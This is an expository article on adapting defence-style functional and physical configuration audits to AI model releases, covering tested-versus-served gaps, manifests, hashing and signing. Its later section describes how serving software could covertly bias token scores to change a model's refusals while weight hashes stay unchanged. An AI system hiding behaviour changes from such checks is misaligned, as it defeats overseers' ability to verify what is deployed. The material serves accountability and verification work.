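# Functional and physical configuration audits applied to AI model releases

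## What configuration audits check, and why AI releases raise the question

Before an AI company releases a model, it tests one version of it, in one set-up, for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. It publishes the results under the model's name, and users then get a system with the same name. Between the tests and the release, and for months afterwards, the company can change the model's weights (the billions of numbers it learned in training), its standing instructions, the filters around it or the computers that run it. The published results may still be accurate for the changed system, but users can't tell from the name alone.

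In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) argue that AI releases lack a chain of custody, meaning a way for an outsider to trace a published result to the model now in use. They examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Most published a good deal about safety, but none published anything that would let an outsider confirm that the model being served was the one documented. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a separate review of 13 providers, reached much the same conclusion. Both reviews judged public documentation, so the companies may well keep better records internally.

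Engineers who build aircraft and weapons have worked on a version of this problem for decades. They use two audits, one functional and one physical, to check that the item a contractor delivers is the item that passed the tests. The audits are part of a wider discipline, configuration management, and are hard to understand without it.

### Configuration management and its two audits

*MIL-HDBK-61A*, a US military handbook, defines configuration management as the process of keeping a product's performance and physical attributes consistent with its requirements, design and operational information throughout its life. This means that the engineers know what they have, the documents describe it correctly, and nobody changes one without the other. The discipline is also used outside weapons programmes. SAE's *EIA649B Configuration Management Standard* (2011) covers anything from a machine screw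 to an airplane, with rigour to suit the product, and FHWA's *Configuration Management*, a guide from the US highway agency, applies it to road-traffic systems.

The controller for a set of traffic lights, a small computer in a roadside cabinet that switches the lamps, is an example of a *configuration item*, which is a piece of hardware or software, or a whole system, that engineers identify, control and audit as a unit. A city might approve a description of the controller that specifies its make, software version 4.1, and a timing plan that holds every direction at red for two seconds between greens. That description, as approved on a particular date, is the *baseline* against which engineers judge every later change.

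Configuration management has five functions, and the city would need all of them:

- **Planning** settles who may approve changes and which items are worth tracking.
- **Identification** gives the controller, its software and its timing plan each a unique label, and ties each label to its documents.
- **Change control** governs what happens when someone wants to shorten the all-red interval. That person writes a proposal, others work out its effects, and a board accepts or refuses it.
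- **Status accounting** is the record of what people have proposed, approved and installed, so that anyone can look up which junctions run version 4.2.
- **Verification and audit** compares the actual lights, and the evidence about them, with that record.

NASA uses the same five functions and keeps four baselines for a project. The first covers the requirements of the whole system, the second the requirements assigned to each part, and the third the detailed design. NASA sets the fourth, the "as-deployed" baseline, at a late review, when it considers the design ready for flight. An AI developer would need an equivalent of the fourth baseline to state exactly what it has deployed to users.

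A *functional configuration audit* uses test and analysis records to check that an item meets its performance specification. A *physical configuration audit* checks that the actual item matches its approved design documentation. For the traffic lights, an auditor doing the functional audit reads the test records to see whether the all-red interval lasted two seconds. An auditor doing the physical audit opens the cabinet and reads the version number.

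Engineers want both audits because if the contractor tested software 4.1 on the bench and then installed 4.2 at the roadside, the test records would be sound but describe a different controller. For NASA's own software, *SWE-084* also uses the audits to check that a release contains every item it should, in the correct version. This is hard to check for an AI model.

### How a model reaches its users

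A large language model produces text one small piece at a time, and its behaviour depends mostly on its weights. In *pretraining*, the developer trains the model to predict a very large body of text, adjusting the weights to reduce its prediction errors. The pretrained model can continue a document but is a poor assistant. In *post-training*, the developer trains it further to answer questions, use tools and decline some requests.

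Throughout training, the developer saves copies of the weights. Each copy is a *checkpoint* (some companies write "snapshot"), and two checkpoints from the same week can behave differently. The tested and shipped versions can first differ at this stage, because testing takes time and training often continues meanwhile. The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that xAI ran every evaluation on a "near-final release checkpoint". That checkpoint may well have been close enough to the released version, but a reader can't tell how close it was.

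An older case, OpenAI's release of its o1 model in late 2024, drew more complaint. OpenAI had run the tests for catastrophic risks on an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions. The blogger Zvi objected in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that the published document carried the released model's name but described a substantially weaker one. Tests on a weaker model can miss dangerous capabilities in the stronger one.

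An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that most scores vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact checkpoint, the run, and the scaffold (the code that gives a model its tools and tasks). A difference that small hardly affects a general impression of a model's ability, but it matters a good deal if the score is just under a threshold at which the developer has promised extra safeguards.

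*Evaluation* creates its own gap, because developers often test the model without the other components it will ship with. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company runs its main safety tests without system-level safeguards, to learn whether the model's underlying behaviour is good enough without other protections. This is a sensible test, and for harmful requests it is probably stricter than testing the released product, but it describes a configuration that the public never uses.

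Anthropic sells one set of weights in two configurations: Claude Fable, which is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos, which is for vetted organisations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 of the pair is more careful than most about identifying what was tested. The company used the final snapshots unless it noted otherwise, and it marks which configuration each test used. Its use of the name Mythos 5.1 is still slightly inconsistent. One passage describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards, while another describes it as relaxing certain safeguards for approved customers. If both descriptions are right, the Mythos that was tested and the Mythos that customers use are different configurations with the same name.

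After testing a model, developers prepare it for serving, which often includes compressing it. The usual method, quantisation, stores each weight with fewer bits, perhaps four instead of sixteen, so that the model needs less memory and costs less to run. Quantisation rounds the weights, so the compressed model is a new set of numbers, though it usually behaves similarly. This isn't a problem if the developer compresses the model before testing it, but outsiders mostly can't tell whether that happened. Of the seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI disclosed the precision at which it serves each model. It listed a 4-bit format for OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120b, while another host, Groq, served the same weights at a precision it did not disclose.

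The model then gets a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the operator places before the user's input. The system prompt alone can change safety results. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its consumer site, claude.ai, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. *Safety filters*, usually smaller programs separate from the model, also block certain requests or answers, and they differ by seller. Microsoft's Azure service applies content filtering to OpenAI models by default, while OpenAI's own programming interface does not apply that filter.

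*Routing* is the step in which software decides which machine, and sometimes which model, will handle a request. *The Name Is Not the Model* describes a June 2026 experiment that sent the same 100 harmful requests to a Google model, gemini-3.1-pro-preview, through two channels at the same time: Google's own interface and OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model providers. A panel of eleven other AI models graded the answers. By the panel's median, the model complied harmfully with 57% of the requests through OpenRouter and 12% through Google. A gap remained between two routes that reported the same version string. The experiment can't determine whether the weights differed or some hidden instruction or policy caused the gap. It covers one model name, one router and 100 prompts, so it shows that a large gap can occur but not how often.

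Some differences are accidental. In August and early September 2025, three bugs made Claude's answers intermittently worse. InfoQ (2025) traced them to the infrastructure, the routing logic and the process that compiles the model's code for particular chips, in a service that ran on three hardware platforms. Anthropic attributed the trouble to "infrastructure bugs alone" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Nobody had decided to change the model, so a procedure that reviews only proposed changes would have had nothing to review, but an audit of the running system might have caught the bugs.

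AI releases can also change through later updates. By Abraham and Bucknall's count, DeepSeek served ten successive releases under the name deepseek-chat over nineteen months. Between March and April 2026, Anthropic made three unrelated changes to Claude Code, its programming product, which caused six weeks of complaints about quality. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), each change reached a different group of users on its own schedule, and the underlying weights never changed. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that stored memory, rules for using tools and workflows can all alter behaviour while the weights stay the same, and recommends testing every update in the configuration that the developer will deploy.

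The audit should therefore cover the whole *served system*, which includes the model and everything else that shapes the answer a user gets, from weights, prompts and filters to inference software, settings, tools and routing. The *as-tested configuration* is the served system that produced the evaluation results, and the *as-deployed configuration* is the one users reach. Abraham and Bucknall sort changes after release into a model layer (the weights), a system layer (components such as prompts, filters and routing) and a surface layer (differences between a company's chatbot and its programming interface). They observe that current rules apply mainly to the model layer. Most of the incidents above happened in the system and surface layers.

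### System cards and safety cases

Two kinds of document present the results of safety testing to people outside the developer. A *system card* is published by the developer and describes how a model was developed, what tests the developer ran, what the results were and which safeguards accompany the release. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Regulators in industries such as nuclear power and rail have long asked for safety cases.

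The numbers in a system card are measurements, so the card needs to identify the fixed version of the model that was measured. OpenAI warns in the GPT-6 Astra card that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions of those models, and so may differ from the scores it published at their launch. Two different scores under the same model name can therefore both be correct. The card also has a change log, with six entries in its first month. One entry corrects results on a set of health questions because OpenAI had misconfigured the test. This is good practice and resembles status accounting, but the log records revisions to the card, and readers can't use it to follow changes in the served system.

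The dependence is tighter in a safety case, where one false premise can invalidate the conclusion. Anthropic's reasoning on biological weapons is roughly a safety case, though it appears in a system card. The company judges that Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but releases it to the public with the same biological safeguards as the previous version. The judgement about ability concerns the weights, and the decision to release depends on the filters. If the company swaps in a more capable checkpoint, or loosens a filter to block fewer legitimate biology requests, the argument no longer describes the running system, even if it was sound at release.

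Good test results may not carry over even to small revisions of a model. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a theoretical and experimental paper, argues that tests of a model's visible answers cannot reliably show whether the model will stay well behaved after an update. Some updates come with new tests. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* contains new safety results for a revision of a model that was already in use.

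### Where the analogy strains

Configuration audits come from defence practice and were not designed for language models. Applying them to model releases relies on an analogy that has to be tested against cases, and it is weak in two places.

A language model has no complete performance specification, because people can ask it for anything and no developer can write down the right response to every request. In the military handbook, a functional audit examines characteristics such as range, speed and reliability, each with its tolerance. The traffic controller's requirements might fill a few pages. A functional audit of a model can still check a developer's particular claims, for example that the model refuses a given share of a given set of requests, but passing it means much less than it does for a controller. Results also vary between runs, so any specification would have to be about rates.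 *The Name Is Not the Model* reports a repeat of the OpenRouter test three days later in which the total stayed at 57 out of 100 but 36 individual decisions flipped.

The served system also changes often. The defence sequence assumes that a design settles, passes its audits and then changes little. AI developers usually follow a similar sequence, in which they train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and deploy it. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains that a model that keeps learning while it serves users has no frozen version to test. Even when the weights are frozen, developers can change prompts and filters far faster than a formal audit could follow.

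Frequent change looks easier to handle than the lack of a specification. NASA holds configuration audits for every software release, with less formality for interim internal ones, so the practice already allows for frequent releases, and software can do much of the comparing. The lack of a specification mainly affects the functional audit. The physical audit checks whether the weights, prompt and filters now in service are the ones that were tested, which requires two accurate lists but no definition of a good answer.

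## How the two audits work in defence acquisition

The US military has had written procedures for both audits for more than fifty years. *Guide for Technical Reviews and Audits* (1971), from the Electronic Systems Division, a US Air Force office that bought electronic systems, describes them much as later standards do. The guide updated an older in-house document to match Pentagon policy of May 1970, so some of the practice is probably older. It placed the audits near the end of a sequence, after four reviews that ran from system requirements to detailed design. The Air Force used the reviews to judge whether a design was developing sensibly, and the audits to check the finished item and its records.

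The sequence later became a military standard, MIL-STD-1521. Its A revision was in use by 1983, when *Handbook for Evaluation and Life Cycle Planning for Software* (Ingram, 1983) listed the preparation needed for each review and audit. The B revision, *Technical Reviews and Audits for Systems, Equipments, and Computer Software* (1985), also included reviews of software specifications and test readiness. In April 1992 the Department of Defense issued *MIL-STD-973*, which combined configuration management requirements from several older standards and incorporated the two audits. A US Air Force notice later cancelled the rest of MIL-STD-1521B without replacement.

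The Department of Defense cancelled MIL-STD-973 in September 2000, during a reform that left more of the design to contractors. The standard is still useful because it sets out each audit step by step. MIL-HDBK-61A, the department's *Configuration Management Guidance* (2001), explains the reasoning behind the steps in a chapter titled *Configuration Verification and Audit*. Neither text is current, but verification and audit is still one of the five configuration management functions in the standards now in use.

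### The functional audit

A functional audit starts from the specification. The buyer can't hold the audit until it has approved the baseline that the auditors will judge the item against. In the specifications of that period, section 3 stated the required performance and section 4 stated how the contractor would verify it.

Under MIL-STD-973, the contractor prepares a matrix with a row for each requirement. Each row references the test plan, procedure and report, and records the result of any demonstration, inspection or analysis and the number of any deficiency report. For a program that controls a water tower's pump, one row might cover the requirement that an alarm sound within five seconds of a sensor failure. An auditor could use that row to find the page of the test report that gives the measured time.

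MIL-STD-973 requires the test data to come from the configuration that the government will accept or the factory will produce. The data can come from a prototype with that configuration or, if the contractor builds no prototype, from the first production article. The auditors also check that the contractor has documented the physical configuration of the tested hardware, because later comparisons depend on that record.

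At the audit, the contractor briefs the team on the whole test effort and must disclose problems without being asked, including every requirement the item failed to meet, with a proposed solution for each. The auditors then compare the test plans and procedures with the official data, and check that the reports describe the tests completely and accurately. Where testing can't fully verify a requirement, they decide whether the contractor's analysis or simulation was good enough. They also confirm that the contractor incorporated and verified every approved change. For software, they review the record of changes made during development and the list of versions in the software library.

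Most of this work is reading. Under the 1971 guide, the team could recommend retests or additional tests, but it mainly relied on tests the contractor had already run. The audit therefore depends heavily on who witnessed those tests. MIL-STD-973 includes a sample certification sheet on which team members sign that the testing was adequate and properly done. Its instructions tell them to confirm that a government representative witnessed each test. They then tick one box to accept the procedures and results, or another to attach a list of deficiencies.

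Another sheet lists *deviations*, which are written permissions to depart from a particular requirement for a set number of units or a set period. A deviation does not change the baseline, so the auditors need the list to tell an unexpected failure from one that the buyer has already agreed to accept. The Department of Defense handbook grades deviations as minor, major or critical. It advises against approving critical deviations, which involve safety, except in the most extenuating circumstances.

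Every discrepancy the auditors find becomes an *action item* with its own form. The first page identifies the item under audit, the contract requirement affected and the problem. The second has the contractor's response, the party responsible for each follow-up action, a due date, and space for the signatures that close the item. The contractor must pursue each discrepancy until it is closed, or at least until the remaining tasks have an owner and a due date.

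The government then gives one of three verdicts. Approval means the contractor completed the audit satisfactorily. Contingent approval means the audit doesn't count as accomplished until the contractor has finished the action items. Disapproval means the audit was seriously inadequate. When the government acknowledges an audit, it doesn't release the contractor from any obligation in the contract.

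For a very large or complex system, the team can audit one functional area at a time and record the discrepancies in each. It may then hold a final summary audit to review the action items from the earlier meetings and record the result for the whole system. Some requirements can only be tested once the parts work together, so the final audit must follow those tests. NASA does the same for its very large systems and sorts the findings into major and minor.

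The follow-up can fail even when the audit itself went well. In 1996 the Department of Defense Inspector General reviewed the audits of the Army's Paladin, a self-propelled howitzer. The Paladin office had carried out the physical audit adequately, on the first system produced, and had confirmed that its action items were closed. For the functional audits, it had not finished verifying that the line items in its matrix of data sources were closed, or deciding whether the unverified ones needed further action. The office therefore couldn't yet confirm that the howitzer met every requirement, which is the purpose of a functional audit, although the finding doesn't show that the howitzer had a defect.

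Even a fully closed functional audit covers only what is in the specification. According to the Department of Defense handbook, if an item doesn't meet its specification, the contractor has to correct it without a contract change. If the item meets the specification but doesn't do what its users need, the usual remedy is a proposed engineering change or a contract change. Auditors use operational test results only where those results show that the design has missed a requirement.

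### The physical audit

Under MIL-STD-973, the government and the contractor together select an actual unit for the physical audit, which can't begin until the functional audit is finished or under way. The contractor first brings the documents up to date with every approved change. It then hands over the product specification, an index of drawings with their revision letters, the manuals and the minutes of the functional audit. It also supplies lists of missing parts, of changes made during testing, and of required changes it has not completed.

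The contractor's most important duty for AI releases is to identify any difference between the unit in the physical audit and the units used for the functional audit, and to certify or demonstrate that the differences don't degrade the item's function. The Electronic Systems Division's 1971 version of this rule required the minutes to record any such difference. The rule allows differences, so a developer in the position of xAI, which tested a near-final checkpoint of Grok 4 Fast, could satisfy it by stating what changed before release and giving evidence that the change didn't degrade the model's function.

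For hardware, the auditors take a representative sample of drawings and compare each one with the manufacturing instructions and with the unit. They check part numbers, materials and whether the unit includes the approved changes. Under the 1971 guide, if a drawing shows four transistors of a certain type, someone counts the transistors in the unit.

For software, the audit team compares the detailed design descriptions with the program listings and examines the disks or tapes that the contractor will deliver. MIL-STD-973 also requires the contractor to regenerate the program, using support software that the government owns or will receive. The team then checks that the result is identical to the delivery media. This test is more demanding because it exposes any step in making the program that the documents leave out.

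The auditors also examine the contractor's system for releasing documents and controlling changes. They inspect only one or a few units, but the buyer will usually receive many more and needs some assurance that the later units will also match the documents.

The written findings fall into two classes, which the 1971 guide and MIL-STD-973 define in almost the same words. A *comment* is a note that someone should look into, but the contractor can pass the audit without acting on it. A *discrepancy* is a variance between what exists and what is acceptable, and the contractor must fix it to pass the audit. The distinction keeps a long list of minor remarks from delaying a delivery, but it also gives the team some discretion to classify an awkward finding as a comment.

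If a contractor redesigns part of the item after the functional audit, the physical audit also verifies that the redesigned parts still meet the performance specification. Otherwise, a part could enter production with accurate drawings but no evidence that it works.

If the audit succeeds and the government approves the product specification, the result is a *product baseline*, an approved set of documents that describes the item as built. From then on, the contractor can change the item only through formal change control. According to the certification package for the physical audit, a product baseline establishes that the documents are accurate, but does not mean that the contractor has delivered an operational system that meets the government's acceptance criteria.

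### How one program can pass either audit and fail the other

Suppose the specification requires the water-tower program to start the pump when the tank falls below 40% full, stop it at 90%, and sound the alarm within five seconds if the level sensor fails.

The contractor tests the program it intends to deliver, and every row of the matrix shows a good result, including an alarm time of three seconds, so the functional audit passes. For the physical audit, the contractor rebuilds the program from the documented source code. The rebuilt file doesn't match the one on the delivery disk, because a programmer fixed a fault in the alarm the night before the test and never put the fix into the source library. The physical audit fails, even though the program the town would receive works. A few years later, another contractor building a new version from the documents would bring the old fault back.

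Now suppose the programmer never made the fix. The rebuilt program matches the delivery disk exactly and the design descriptions are fully accurate, so the physical audit passes. But the functional audit fails because the test report gives an alarm time of eight seconds, which is too slow.

The functional and physical audits of a piece of software may run at the same time. The Department of Defense handbook explains that the final software design verified by the functional audit normally becomes the production design, so combining the audits saves time and staff. For hardware, contractors often run the functional audit on pre-production prototypes, which may not represent what the factory will make, so the physical audit commonly takes place later, early in production. *Configuration Management Best Practices* (Duncan and Lager, 2014) suggests holding the physical audit of software after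 integration testing, and that of hardware in stages that follow its assembly or testing.

A language model may be more like hardware than software in this respect. If the developer compresses the weights after testing them, a production step separates the tested item from the delivered one. The reason for running the audits together then no longer holds, unless the developer repeats the tests on the compressed version.

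### Who conducts the audits, and how

An audit has three phases, and the handbook treats preparation as just as important as the audit itself. Before the audit, the two sides agree on the schedule, agenda, facilities, participants and rules of conduct. Duncan and Lager recommend that the plan name the specific units under audit, the documents the team will examine, and each team member's function. Naming the units and documents in advance prevents anyone from choosing them after seeing which ones are in good order.

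The audit usually takes place at the contractor's plant, with one chairperson from each side. Under MIL-STD-973, the team gets free access to the production and testing areas and to staff from the engineering, manufacturing and quality departments. The contractor keeps minutes, and both sides can read each day's minutes before the next session. The minutes should record the reason for rejecting any recommendation.

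Afterwards, the contractor publishes the minutes and completes its remaining tasks, and the government notifies it of the result in writing. Under the 1971 guide, the contractor had five working days to publish the minutes, and the government had ten more to say what further action it wanted.

Who conducts each audit depends on which documents the government controls. The government normally conducts the functional audit of any item whose performance specification it controls. It conducts the physical audit if it also controls the detailed design, which covers the drawings and parts as well as the required performance. If it doesn't control the detailed design, the contractor must still hold an internal physical audit to establish a known starting point for production. Prime contractors audit their subcontractors, and the government may choose to attend.

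An audit record can also matter in court. When US courts decide whether the government and its contractor are liable, one test they apply is whether the government took part in the design and exercised discretion over it. The handbook notes in a footnote that configuration audits help document that discretion, even when the government leaves most of the design to the contractor.

### The argument over control of the design

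Before the reform that began in June 1994, the government typically took control of the detailed design and so conducted both audits. Under the reform, as summarised in the foreword to the Department of Defense handbook, the government should ask contractors how they intend to apply their own standard practices instead of imposing a military standard on them. It should usually limit its control to performance. It should also oversee contractors by checking that their processes are adequate, and inspect the product itself less.

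This is reasonable because if a radio meets its requirements for range and reliability, the buyer gains little by approving each component but still pays for the reviews and the delay. The reformers made an exception for cases where the government needs to buy an identical item. The department adopted the industry standard EIA-649 in February 1999 and cancelled MIL-STD-973 the following year.

Although the handbook was written to support the reform, it contains part of the reply to the reformers. The military has to repair its equipment, buy spares for it and connect it to other equipment, often long after the contractor has delivered it. If the documents are wrong, support staff may buy the wrong spares, or engineers may redesign a part from inaccurate information. This is why the handbook still calls for a physical audit when the government doesn't plan to control the design. Someone still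 has to compare the equipment with its documents, although the reform changes who does it.

A cancellation notice of October 2009 called EIA-649 "almost a complete duplication" of MIL-STD-973 and said it could serve as a replacement. That may be fair as to subject matter, but it is misleading about legal force. The foreword to the B revision of EIA-649 says that it is "not written as a requirements document, per se". Gurule and Christensen (2015), in *EIA-649-1 Configuration Management Requirements for Defense Contracts*, report that defence contracts applied the standard inconsistently as a result.

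In 2010 the Air Force told the department's standardisation council that several cancelled standards, including MIL-STD-973, needed to be reinstated. A working group reported in 2011 that no suitable standard existed, and the council agreed. The department issued an interim military standard, MIL-STD-3046, in March 2013, while another group drafted a permanent companion to EIA-649 and worked through more than 3,750 comments on it. That companion, EIA-649-1, was published in November 2014 and contains the "shall" statements that a contract needs.

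Christensen chaired the group that drafted EIA-649-1, so the article is not neutral. But its main point is hard to dispute, since the department cancelled a binding standard to save money and later had to commission binding language again. The reformers also kept much of their position, because the new standard came from an industry body and the buyer is supposed to select from it.

Three documents now matter most, and they differ in force:

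- **EIA-649C**, SAE International's *Configuration Management Standard* (2019), sets out the five functions and the principles behind them. A supplier has to follow it only if the buyer turns the principles into contract terms, for example by approving the supplier's plan and making that plan a requirement.
- **EIA-649-1A**, SAE International's *Configuration Management Requirements for Defense Contracts* (2020), contains requirements that are ready for a contract. The buyer is meant to tailor them, and SAE International recommends against putting the whole standard on contract.
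- **MIL-HDBK-61B**, the Department of Defense's *Configuration Management Guidance* (2020), replaced MIL-HDBK-61A. It gives guidance and best practices only, and nobody can cite it as a requirement. There is also an amended issue, 61B(1).

In defence, the duty to hold an audit comes from a contract. An AI developer that voluntarily adopted EIA-649 would have a sensible set of principles, but its users would have no contract term entitling them to demand an audit or see the result.

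### Repeat audits and records that drift

A contractor normally goes through one functional audit for each item. After that, a change requires only the verification specified in its change proposal, which can range from a short analysis to a long programme of tests.

The physical audit is more likely than the functional audit to need repeating. The Department of Defense handbook recommends repeating it, for example, when a production line restarts after a shutdown of several years, or when a new manufacturer takes over a design that is fairly complex or hard to make. This applies whether the government or the contractor controls the design. The Electronic Systems Division was stricter in 1971 and required a physical audit of the first item from any new contractor, even if an earlier contractor's first item had passed.

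In both of the handbook's cases, the drawings may be the same as before, but the factory has changed, including its workers, tools and suppliers. The old audit is no evidence about the new factory. A similar problem arises when several companies host the same openly available weights. For example, Together AI and Groq both serve gpt-oss-120b, and an audit of one company's service would provide little evidence about the other's.

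Even a perfect product baseline goes out of date once the equipment is in use. The aim is to keep an exact record of each unit through every repair and modification, but this sometimes fails. The causes the handbook lists include haste, unauthorised changes, overwork, unfinished paperwork, carelessness and cannibalisation, in which a mechanic takes a part from one unit to repair another and so makes both units' records wrong. The list applies to software as well as hardware.

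Sometimes a unit's records become so unreliable that staff must work out what it contains before they can maintain or modify it. They do this by inspecting the unit against the approved documents, much as in a physical audit. They can then resolve any differences by restoring the unit to match the documents or correcting the records to match the unit. Correcting the records is usually easier, but it makes sense only if the unit is acceptable as it stands, which an inspection of parts can't establish.

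Duncan and Lager recommend checking systems in use periodically against their current baseline documents, without waiting for a problem. They particularly recommend checking whether approved modifications have been made to the equipment.

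## Listing and hashing the parts of a served model

An auditor who inspects a howitzer starts from an index of drawings with their revision letters. The nearest equivalent for an AI release is a *manifest*, a signed list of the served system's parts that gives each part's version and, where possible, its *hash*. A hash is a short, fixed-length value computed from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes it. An auditor can therefore check whether two copies of a very large file match by comparing their hashes.

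### A manifest with ten items

Suppose a developer releases an assistant called Heron 2, and a user asks it a question. Routing rules determine where the question goes, and an input filter checks it. A *chat template* then arranges the system prompt, the earlier conversation and the new question into one text, with markers showing where each turn begins. The *tokenizer* cuts this text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number.

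The inference software runs these numbers through the weights, at some numerical precision, and computes a probability for every possible next token. It picks a token according to the sampling settings, then repeats this until the answer is complete. While producing the answer, the model may use a tool such as web search, if it has permission. An output filter checks the answer before the user sees it.

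The manifest for Heron 2 has an entry for each of these parts:

| Item | Entry for Heron 2 | What a change could do | How to identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 160 files, 800 GB in all | Further training can alter any ability or any refusal | Hash |
| Tokenizer | One vocabulary file | The model receives different numbers for the same text and may misread it | Hash |
| Chat template | One text file | Without the right markers, the model may take a user's text for the operator's instructions | Hash |
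| Numerical precision | 16-bit weights, rounded to 8 bits on loading | Rounding can tip the choice between two nearly equal tokens, and the rest of the answer then differs | Hash any compressed files; describe rounding done on loading |
| Inference software | Release 3.4, on one type of chip | A bug or an update can shift the probabilities or cut long conversations short | Hash the software; give versions for chips and drivers |
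| Sampling defaults | Temperature 0.7 | A higher temperature makes unlikely answers more frequent, including unsafe ones | Hash the settings file |
| System prompt | Version 31 | One added or deleted instruction can change what the model declines | Hash the fixed text; describe any part that varies by user |
| Input and output filters | Two small models, each with a threshold | A looser threshold lets through requests that the filter blocked in testing | Hash the models and their settings |
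| Tool permissions | Web search allowed, email not allowed | A new tool gives the model new ways to act | Hash the permissions file; give versions for outside services |
| Routing rules | Overflow traffic goes to a smaller model | A user may reach a different model under the same name | Hash the rules; describe the traffic that triggers them |

Most of these parts are files, so the developer can hash them. The exceptions are mostly outside the developer's control. If another company provides Heron's web search, the developer may know the service only by a version name, and nobody can hash the pages that a future search will return.

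Some features of serving software have no obvious row, such as adjusting the model's scores for particular tokens or altering its internal calculations while it runs. Heron's developer could list score adjustments under sampling defaults and internal alterations under inference software. Listing them somewhere matters more than which row they go in.

A developer can also publish the hash of a part while keeping the part itself secret. Nobody could guess a long system prompt word for word, but an outsider could discover a short setting, such as the temperature, by hashing every plausible value until one matched. The usual fix is to add a long random string to the file before hashing it and show the string only to the auditor.

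### How a hash works

SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. It reads a file in blocks of 64 bytes and mixes each block into a running 256-bit value, using 64 rounds of simple operations such as shifting and adding. The final value is the hash, usually written as 64 characters. The mixing spreads the effect of every block across the whole value, so a tiny change in the file produces an unrelated hash. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

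Since there are more possible files than possible hashes, some files must share a hash. But finding two that do by trial and error would take around 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, which is far beyond any computer. Making an altered file match the hash of one particular original would take even more attempts.

The hash function must finish each block before it starts the next, so a single hash over all of Heron's weights would take about 13 minutes at one gigabyte per second. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes a faster method in which a program hashes the files separately and in parallel. For extremely large models, the program can also hash portions of each file. It can then compute a *root hash* over the whole list of hashes, which identifies the model with one value.

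For Heron 2, the program builds a tree of hashes. It hashes each portion of a weight file, then hashes the list of those values to get the file's hash. It hashes the list of 160 file names and file hashes to get the root. If someone alters one number in file 37, the hashes of the portion containing it, the file, and the root all change. The other 159 file hashes stay the same, so an auditor who finds an unexpected root can trace the change to one portion of one file. Someone who uses only a few of the files can check those alone.

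### Different hashes for nearly the same model

A file's hash depends on its exact bytes, and developers can store the same model as many different sets of bytes. Suppose the serving team rearranges Heron's weights into 80 larger files to suit its machines, a step called *resharding*. Every file hash changes and so does the root, although the weights are the same numbers and the model should behave as before.

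Converting the weights to another file format has the same effect. OWASP CycloneDX, a project that maintains a standard for software inventories, describes the common formats in its *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* (March 2026). A safetensors file contains descriptive data followed by the weights, so adding a comment to the descriptive data would change the hash. A GGUF file can also contain default settings and the prompt template. One hash may therefore cover several of the ten items in a GGUF release, and a changed hash would not show whether the template or the weights were edited.

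Quantisation changes a model's weights, usually with little effect on its behaviour. But even careful quantisation changes the hash as completely as retraining the model to be dangerous would, so a mismatch shows that something changed but not how much.

A developer can reduce the false alarms by putting the named blocks of weights into a standard order and number format, then hashing each block. The hashes would stay the same after resharding or any conversion that preserves the numbers exactly, but quantisation would change them. A developer that quantises a model therefore has to record which model it started from and what it did. CycloneDX has a field for this, *pedigree*, which lists a model's ancestors. The guide also recommends a separate entry for each quantised version. Its example is a public repository for Qwen3-8B that contains four such versions, so a test result for "Qwen3-8B"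 from that repository is ambiguous unless the tester names the file.

The precision entry has to be separate from the weights entry because some inference software rounds the weights as it loads them. The files on disk then keep their original hash, but the machine calculates with the rounded values.

### What can change while the weights stay fixed

A matching weight hash is easier to misread than a mismatch because it looks reassuring. The three changes behind the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026 did not alter the weights, so comparing weight hashes would not have revealed them.

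Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, proves how far this can go. Let $P(w)$ be the probability that the model gives to token $w$ at some point in a conversation. Before choosing a token, the serving software can add an adjustment $b(w)$ to each token's score, which makes the new probability proportional to $P(w)\,e^{b(w)}$. Suppose that the operator would prefer some other set of probabilities, $Q(w)$. It sets

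$$b(w) = \log \frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}$$

and the software then produces exactly $Q$. The only condition is that $Q$ can't include a token to which the model gives no chance at all.

For example, suppose Heron starts to refuse a harmful request with probability 0.8 and to comply with probability 0.2. If the software subtracts 1.39 from the score of the token that begins a refusal and adds 1.39 to the score of the token that begins compliance, the two probabilities swap, but every weight file still has the hash it had during the safety tests.

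The proof covers one choice of token at a time. To imitate a different model through a whole conversation, the operator would need adjustments that depend on everything written so far, which might be as much work as running the other model. Camargo also presents no measurements, and describes hidden steering as feasible without showing that any company does it. Still, the argument shows that a weight hash alone can't support a claim about behaviour. Conversely, two systems with different weights can give identical outputs, so an auditor who sees only the outputs can't tell which part of the system produced a change, and needs the manifest to find out.

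### Signatures and provenance

Because anyone can compute a hash, a person who tampers with Heron's weights can hash the altered files and publish the new values beside them. To guard against this, the developer signs the manifest with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the manifest has changed.

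The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a standard for this called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that an OMS signature file lists every file in a bundle with its hash, and one signature covers the whole list. The bundle can include weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets. The signature is in a separate file, so the developer doesn't have to repackage the model. To verify a download, a program checks the signature, recomputes the hash of each file on disk and compares it with the list.

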